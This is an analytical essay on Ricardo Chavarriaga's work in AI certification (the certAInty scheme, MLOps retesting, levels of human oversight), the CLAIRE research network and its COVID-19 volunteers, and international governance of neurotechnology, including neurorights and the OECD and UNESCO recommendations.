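Frischknecht-Gruber, Denzel and colleagues (2025), in *AI Assessment in Practice*, describe a later version with 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance.

| Area | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |

The numbers partly reflect what researchers know how to test. Reliability has about three means of compliance per objective, and the group considered more than 55 measures and 95 methods for it. Human oversight has the most objectives but barely one means of compliance for each. Fairness and privacy were to be added later, so software that sorted job applications unfairly could do well in every area listed.

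The group tried the methods on a second case, detecting vehicles on construction sites. ZHAW says this included tests for weather and image distortions. Both cases involve image recognition, whereas Chavarriaga's magazine article is largely about difficulties with generative AI. Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues acknowledge that large language models will need new requirements and methods, because their output depends on context and is partly a matter of opinion. The scheme is therefore least developed for chatbots, which are the systems a small firm is most likely to buy.

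### Repeating the tests

A certificate describes a system as it was when it was tested. If the developer retrains the skin-lesion model on new photographs, the accuracy measured in the test may no longer apply. *MLOps as Enabler of Trustworthy AI* (Billeter, Denzel and colleagues, 2024) proposes building the tests into the software that developers already use to train and release models. These tools and practices are usually called MLOps, short for machine learning operations.

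Their system automatically runs the relevant training and tests whenever the model's code or data changes. It stores each result with the version of the model that produced it, so an auditor can trace when a score fell and what had changed. The tests are also meant to keep inadequate models from reaching users.

This only partly answers the objection about ageing certificates. The demonstration covers data preparation, training and evaluation, but not monitoring after release. A clinic might buy a new camera or start seeing different patients without anyone changing the code. A firm that rents its model from a supplier may not know when the model changes. A person also has to interpret explanations such as the coloured maps, which the software cannot track automatically.

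Assessing a system only once it is finished can also be too late. In *Continuous Assessment Driven Requirements Elicitation For Trustworthy AI Systems* (2025), Fedorova, Stefani and colleagues, including Chavarriaga, adapted the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI to the design phase of a tool for railway management. They sorted the concerns into those that matter now, those that will matter later and those that do not apply, and turned the relevant ones into design requirements. For example, "can a person override the system?" might become a requirement that the dispatcher's screen always offer an alternative route. Adding this during design is much cheaper than rebuilding a finished screen. But a team may postpone an awkward concern and then forget it, so somebody has to be responsible for the list.

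### When people and software decide together

The railway tool belongs to AI4REALNET, a European project running until March 2027. According to ZHAW's *Responsible AI Innovation*, the project covers electricity, rail and air-traffic networks, where AI is meant to support the people who have traditionally operated them. Chavarriaga is on the project team and co-wrote *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi et al., 2025).

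Certification is harder here because the result depends on the operator as well as the software. The certAInty scheme distinguishes four levels of human involvement. At the first level, the software only assists and a person makes every decision. At the second, it acts partly by itself but needs a person's confirmation. At the third, it runs almost entirely by itself while a person watches and occasionally overrides it. At the fourth, it runs without human involvement.

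Requiring a person to confirm software's recommendations does not guarantee better decisions. Suppose software recommends the right train to hold back 90% of the time. A dispatcher corrects half of the wrong recommendations but also rejects one in ten of the right ones. Together they make the right decision 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5), which is worse than the software alone. The dispatcher might still be worth having if the corrected errors were the dangerous ones, but nobody could learn any of this by testing the software alone.

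Billeter and colleagues knew of no measure for whether a system leaves people enough control. People who only monitor a device show weaker error signals, which suggests one reason such control is hard to measure. A dispatcher who has approved 200 good recommendations in a row may be slow to notice a bad one. A convincing test would require real operators to work long, mostly uneventful shifts, which is expensive, and to face rare emergencies, which is possible only in a simulator.

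### Advice, certificates and independence

Chavarriaga also chairs the subgroup on principles for IEEE P2863, a recommended practice for how organisations govern AI. He was deputy leader of a ZHAW project that trained assessors for CertifAIEd, IEEE's programme for certifying the ethics of AI systems. CertifAIEd covers bias and privacy, which certAInty had not yet addressed.

Chavarriaga also co-founded the Swiss Centre for Responsible AI (SCRAI). According to ZHAW's *Shaping AI responsibly*, SCRAI helps companies and public bodies with AI strategy, governance and processes. It began with public funding and has since become an independent association. Four Zurich institutions contribute expertise in technology, law, education and design.

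This creates a conflict of interest. SCRAI advises on responsible AI, so it benefits when firms believe they need advice, and Chavarriaga's article recommends it by name. ZHdK's *AI-BRIDGE*, which describes the centre under an earlier project name, lists three insurers, Roche Diagnostics and the chipmaker Nvidia among its partners. Such companies might prefer requirements that they already meet. But the partners also include AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning organisation, and the magazine states Chavarriaga's role at SCRAI. His four questions are also free to use.

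The conflict is sharper for certificates. CertX helped write the certAInty scheme and now bases services on it. The two main papers on the scheme include only a few of its objectives, so outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding the scheme is. Publishing the objectives and pass marks would help, as would a rule that nobody certifies a system they have advised on.

A certificate may also have less legal effect than buyers assume. The EU Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves, although ZHAW describes certification as mandatory for high-risk AI under the Act. Where the Act requires an outside assessment, the EU may not accept a Swiss one. VISCHER reported in 2025 that the EU had for years refused to update its agreement with Switzerland on recognising each other's assessments, so Swiss suppliers would have to obtain theirs in the EU.

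## European research networks and international governance

Recognition of certificates is one of several matters that Switzerland cannot settle alone. Chavarriaga has also worked on cross-border cooperation, through a European network of AI laboratories and in international discussions about neurotechnology.

### What CLAIRE set out to do

Holger Hoos of Leiden University, Morten Irgens of Oslo Metropolitan University and Philipp Slusallek of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) launched CLAIRE in June 2018. Their vision document had 600 signatories. According to CLAIRE's *About* page, the launch was partly a response to a letter of intent from two months earlier, in which 25 European countries pledged to do more for AI research.

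CLAIRE argued that if Europe fell behind in AI, it would lose researchers and income and come to depend on foreign technology and the values built into it. It proposed a network of research centres around a hub modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The hub would have "Google-scale" computing but no permanent scientific staff, so researchers would work there for a time and take what they learned home. In 2020 CLAIRE largely endorsed the European Commission's plans for AI and singled out the proposal for such a "lighthouse centre", as AIhub's *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020) reports.

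CLAIRE calls its approach "human-centred AI". In DFKI's *Experts in artificial intelligence sign letter calling European action*, Hoos explained this as AI that complements human intelligence instead of replacing it, and helps people overcome their limitations and biases. DFKI's *Scientists From All Across Europe Meet to Strengthen Europe’s Global Position* defines it as socially compatible technology based on human values and judgement. A system can fit one definition but not the other. Hiring software that leaves the final decision to a manager complements human judgement, but it may still pass on the firm's old prejudices. An automatic insulin pump replaces the patient's judgement, but it may serve the patient very well. Neither definition includes a test for whether a system is human-centred. The certAInty scheme attempts one with its levels of human involvement.

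The network changed its acronym to CAIRNE on 1 October 2024, according to L3S, a German member institute. CAIRNE says that the old acronym turned out to be a trademark, and that its legal name and mission stay the same. It counts more than 500 research groups in 39 countries as members. It promotes European AI, helps laboratories work together and takes part in EU research projects, but sells no AI products.

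Chavarriaga heads CLAIRE's Swiss office, which connects laboratories with companies, public bodies and international organisations. CLAIRE lists 19 Swiss research groups in the network and several public events in 2021, on subjects such as AI in agriculture and public trust in digital tools against Covid-19.

Chavarriaga has said little about the network himself. ZHAW's *Claire Switzerland* quotes him as calling its vision a blueprint for steering AI "for the benefit of all". The quote endorses the general aim but does not mention European competitiveness, which takes up much of CLAIRE's own material. He did join the call for a European hub, in a paper on what the network's volunteers achieved during the pandemic.

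### The COVID-19 volunteers

CLAIRE launched its COVID-19 initiative on 20 March 2020, and 150 volunteers had joined by the end of the month. AIhub's *CLAIRE COVID-19 Initiative Video Series* introduces Chavarriaga as coordinator of the taskforce in the last of its interviews with team leaders. He was one of six coordinators, and CLAIRE names two of the others, Gianluca Bontempi and Emanuela Girardi, as co-leaders.

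Volunteers could choose from eleven topics, seven of which attracted enough people and a leader. The table's figures come from *The CLAIRE COVID-19 initiative* (Bontempi, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2021), which gives two different counts for two of the groups. The figures add up to more than 150, presumably because people could join several groups.

| Group | Volunteers | Work reported |
|---|---|---|
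| Medical imaging | 47 or 48 | A review of AI diagnosis from scans; plans to compare published models |
| Mobility and symptoms | 36 | Forecasts of healthcare needs from self-reported symptoms and movement |
| Scheduling | 30 | Staff rosters and operating-room plans with a hospital in Genoa |
| Bioinformatics | 25 or 35 | A public dataset for finding existing drugs that might work against the virus |
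| Epidemiology | 10 | Models for comparing prevention measures |
| Social media | 8 | Tracking of unreliable information |
| Robotics | 5 | A catalogue of robots on offer and robots needed |

The drug dataset is the clearest success. The group combined data on human proteins, the virus, genes and drugs into one network and released it within two months. The taskforce also catalogued 129 funding calls, datasets and other initiatives so that volunteers would not repeat others' work.

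Some other results owe less to the initiative. The misinformation observatory came from the group leader's own laboratory in Italy. The imaging volunteers took longer, but they helped build software for comparing diagnostic models on supercomputers. *Bringing AI pipelines onto cloud-HPC* (2021) thanks researchers in Italy, Romania, Britain and Portugal for that work. Bontempi and colleagues wrote about their own project while much of it was unfinished. They report what the groups produced, but not whether it changed anyone's treatment or any government's decision.

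The main obstacles lay outside AI. Doctors and officials were too busy with the pandemic to explain what they needed, so the teams had to guess. Hospitals collected data in different formats and often lacked the computers or software to use advanced AI. Researchers were unsure what privacy law allowed. Coordinating dozens of strangers online also took time, and teams tended to fall back on the simplest tools and on people they already knew.

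Bontempi and colleagues made seven recommendations. Qualified volunteers should come forward even though authorities are hard to reach, and crisis planners should take volunteers into account. Researchers should settle ethics, data standards and licences at the start, and learn the collaboration tools that software companies use. Hospitals and AI researchers should form lasting partnerships before the next crisis. Europe should build a large AI hub and a shared space for research data that protects privacy.

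The paper's evidence best supports the hospital partnerships. The fastest teams were those whose topics were close to what they already knew, and the leader of the scheduling group had published on nurse rosters two years earlier. The case for a hub is weaker because CLAIRE had wanted one since 2018, and a volunteer effort that worked without a hub is poor evidence that Europe needs one. A better argument in the paper is that large institutes, such as Germany's Robert Koch Institute, could redeploy their experts quickly and give authorities a single point of contact.

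In a case study for the UN's Internet Governance Forum, CLAIRE suggested quick exceptions in emergencies, with oversight, so that researchers could reuse existing data. Bontempi and colleagues, however, warned that systems set up in a crisis may be hard to scale back and could permanently erode privacy. Neither text proposes an expiry date, which would reconcile the two positions. For example, access to phone location data might lapse after 90 days unless a parliament renewed it.

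In *The CLAIRE COVID-19 Initiative* (2020), Bontempi, Chavarriaga and colleagues also wanted the international talks on AI governance then under way to produce permanent ways of finding experts, keeping them in contact with policymakers and sharing data in an emergency.

### The argument of the 2023 Geneva paper

By then Chavarriaga was a fellow of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and was speaking regularly to international bodies about neurotechnology. He lists talks for the OECD and the World Intellectual Property Organization in 2021. In August 2022 he was an invited expert at the advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council, and that October he spoke at the summit of the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that tries to prepare diplomats for new science. Geneva has since hosted broader talks on AI, including the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance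 of 6–7 July 2026, which Kawamori covers in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*.

*Neurotechnologies* (Chavarriaga, Rickli and Mantellassi, April 2023), a short paper, is the fullest statement of the position he shares with colleagues there. It starts from the observation that AI and neurotechnology are converging. Brain-computer interfaces need AI to turn brain activity into commands or to infer a person's state, and AI researchers have borrowed ideas from the brain.

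They next argue that AI brings risks as well as benefits. Neuroscientists do most of their research in high-income countries and have a poor understanding of differences between the sexes, so a device may work less well for some people than for others. AI also creates demand for large collections of brain data, which thieves can steal and companies can use for profiling. Neurotechnology also has its own risks. For instance, some patients with electrodes implanted deep in the brain have reported changes in personality.

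The third premise is that the rules depend on how a technology is used. Medical devices go through established approval procedures, consumer electronics face weaker regulation and change quickly, and military projects have different oversight. Yet one product can contain both medical and consumer parts.

Companies do about 70% of research and development in OECD countries, but few have systematically taken up ethical recommendations, which are often too vague to apply. The 70% covers all research and development, so it does not show who develops neurotechnology. The claim about uptake matters more, because it implies that further statements of principle will achieve little unless they come with ways to carry them out.

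Chavarriaga and colleagues draw five recommendations from this:

1. Build tools to monitor trends in neurotechnology, its effects and the policies that apply to it.
2. Combine soft law, treaties, regulation, technical standards and ethical guidance into a coherent set.
3. Develop the framework through a global process that includes governments, companies and the people most likely to be affected, especially minorities.
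4. Coordinate it with discussions on AI, data protection, bioethics and bioweapons.
5. Give journalists, policymakers and organisational leaders a balanced understanding of the technology.

The paper mentions virtual-reality headsets in rehabilitation as a mixture of consumer and clinical technology. Suppose a woman recovering from a stroke uses one at home, with EEG sensors attached. When she imagines reaching for a cup, medical software decodes her brain activity and moves a virtual arm. Then the headset's maker installs an update that delays the picture by a tenth of a second. A gamer would hardly notice, but the decoding depends on the exact moment she saw the cup, so it starts to fail.

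A monitoring tool could show regulators that clinics were using consumer headsets, though probably not that this update had broken this decoder. Combining instruments would help more. Medical rules could cover the software, data protection law could cover the recordings, and a technical standard could cover the timing. But somebody would still have to retest the system after each update. The clinic cannot see the code, the software company may not know about the update, and the headset's maker never sold a medical device. The recommendation is for the instruments to fit together, but it does not specify who must do the retesting.

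Coordination with AI governance would also address differences in accuracy that an overall average hides. If the decoder recognised 85% of men's attempts and 65% of women's, the overall rate in a trial with equal numbers of each would be 75%. The fairness tests common in AI would measure accuracy for each group separately. Including patients in the process could raise questions that engineers might not ask, such as whether the headset's maker may use a record of the user's concentration to choose advertisements.

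### Whether the mind needs new rights

In 2017, Roberto Andorno and Marcello Ienca in Zurich and a team led by Rafael Yuste in the United States separately proposed new human rights to protect the mind. These rights, which supporters call neurorights, include mental privacy, protection of free will and fair access to devices that enhance mental abilities.

The strongest reason for new rights is that much privacy law relies on consent, while many brain signals are involuntary. For example, a person can agree to let a robot detect the error signals that Chavarriaga studied, which occur when someone notices a mistake, but cannot choose which mistakes trigger them. Andrew (2025), in *Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance*, adds that it is unclear whether the law should treat brain signals as medical information, biometric data or something new.

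Chile went furthest. According to Chavarriaga and colleagues, it amended its constitution to protect mental privacy and free will and to prevent discrimination in access to neurotechnology. A further bill, still before the Chilean Congress when they wrote, would regulate even entertainment devices as medical ones and treat neural data as a human organ, which nobody may buy or sell. The bill would close the gap in the headset example by making the headset's maker follow medical rules, but it would also apply those rules to meditation headbands.

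Critics reply that existing law already protects privacy, equality, consent and freedom. They also find the new concepts too vague. Philosophers do not agree on what free will is, so a court could hardly decide whether a device had violated it. A strict right to mental integrity might stop surgeons from operating on the brain. Other critics fear a conflict with disability rights, or think Chile legislated before anyone understood the technology well enough.

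The critics are persuasive about free will but less so about mental privacy, which a law could define through specific acts, such as recording a worker's brain activity as a condition of employment. Such a law would not necessarily require a new human right, and the UN Human Rights Council has so far tended to favour existing ones. Heilprin (2026), in *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind*, quotes a 2025 resolution that stresses "applying the existing human rights framework" while noting that the technologies may lack adequate regulation.

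Chavarriaga and colleagues think binding law remains an option despite the criticisms, but they want laws "lean and flexible enough to be updated" as the technology and knowledge of its effects develop. They also cite softer approaches, such as Spain's charter of digital rights, which guides the authorities without binding them, and early FDA guidance issued while the agency gathers evidence for later rules.

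Flexible rules are better suited to technical limits, such as a cap on electrical current, than to rights. People value constitutional rights partly because a government cannot easily revise them, and a company could lobby to weaken a flexible law as easily as a scientist could argue for improving it. One solution would be to make a few prohibitions hard to change, such as a ban on compulsory brain monitoring at work, and leave technical requirements to rules that regulators can update.

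### Military rivalry

Armies are interested in brain interfaces that could control exoskeletons, manage soldiers' emotions or speed up their work with robots. Chavarriaga and colleagues admit that major powers may refuse to give up such technology for fear of falling behind, which would weaken most international agreements.

In a hypothetical example, two rival states each gain 3 if both hold back from developing a technology and 1 if both develop it. A state that develops it alone gains 4, and the other gets 0. Each state does better by developing it whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. A treaty changes this only if the expected penalty for breaking it outweighs the extra gain of 1 from developing the technology alone. If inspectors caught one breach in five, the penalty would have to exceed 5.

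The paper responds that rivalries "should not lead to a downgrading of ethical standards", but it gives states no new reason to uphold those standards. The proposed monitoring tools would draw on sources such as policy databases, which are unlikely to reveal a secret programme, and an EEG cap looks the same whether its use is military or medical. Coordination with discussions on bioweapons is more promising, because diplomats in that field have long experience with research that has both peaceful and military uses. Chavarriaga had spoken at a German Foreign Office workshop on arms control in 2021 and at a conference in New Delhi in October 2022 that prepared for a review of the Biological Weapons Convention.

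The recommendations could still have an effect where a state can act without waiting for its rival. An army can let soldiers refuse a brain implant, and guarantee those who accept one medical care for it after they leave, with little military disadvantage. Governments can also regulate clinics and consumer products without an arms agreement, as long as they do not exempt a product simply because the army might want it.

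### From the OECD to UNESCO

When the Geneva paper appeared, the main international agreement was the OECD's 2019 recommendation on responsible innovation in neurotechnology. It took five years to prepare and sets out nine principles for governments, universities, companies and investors. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe it as the first negotiated international statement in the field. But it is not legally binding, and most OECD members are wealthy countries.

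UNESCO's 194 member states later adopted a broader instrument, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, at a conference in Samarkand in November 2025. It followed six years of work linked to UNESCO's efforts on AI ethics, according to Smedley (2025). UNESCO argues that a global instrument is necessary because data that reveal mental states can cross borders in milliseconds, and because one country's decision to allow neurotechnology in schools or workplaces can affect other countries. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* explains that the text covers devices from design to disposal and addresses companies and research organisations as well as states.

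This is close to the Geneva paper's proposal in scope, membership and connection to AI. However, it is not legally binding, so it faces the problem the paper identified with earlier recommendations, that companies seldom adopted them. Its influence will probably depend on whether governments copy it into law or make it a condition of funding and public contracts.

Chavarriaga's list of events includes UNESCO's meeting of 12–16 May 2025 on the draft but doesn't give his role, so it does not show that he influenced the text. It also includes a lecture on AI governance at the Technical University of Munich that month and a seminar called "AI for Good and for Everyone" at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in October. It has no talk or signed statement specifically on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

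### Assessing who controls an AI system

Global membership does not guarantee that poorer countries have much influence over the technology itself. *Decoloniality impact assessment for AI*, a 2025 paper by Eke, Chavarriaga and Stahl, proposes a way to examine this imbalance in individual AI projects. "Decoloniality" means identifying and undoing patterns of power that colonial rule left behind, such as outsiders collecting a community's data and keeping the control and profit.

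The assessment would supplement existing ones, including the fundamental-rights assessments in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's method for judging effects on rights and democracy. Suppose a foreign company records speakers of a minority language to build a voice assistant for rural clinics. An ordinary assessment would check whether the company collected the recordings lawfully and whether the assistant made more mistakes for some speakers than for others.

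Eke, Chavarriaga and Stahl would also require the company to map who holds power over the project and how colonial history shaped that power. The company would need the community's consent as well as each speaker's. An audit would check whether the recordings had lost their context, whose knowledge the labels reflected and who controlled storage and access. The company would have to support the language, protect the community's cultural property and share the benefits, for example through local jobs and training. Approval of the design and its release would depend on sharing these benefits. The assessment would apply at every stage and every level of risk, whereas the EU's is limited to certain uses.

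Collective consent is the hardest requirement to apply. A village council might refuse the assistant when some residents want it, or accept it when some do not, and somebody has to decide whether the council speaks for them. Local storage could give a community real control over its recordings, but it costs more where data centres are scarce and may make pooling data across countries harder. Pooling matters for neurotechnology because a decoder needs recordings from many populations to work for all of them.

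Applying the full procedure to every low-risk project would also burden small local developers, whom the assessment is partly meant to help. A short initial check could reduce this burden by limiting the full assessment to projects that use a marginalised community's data or affect its services.
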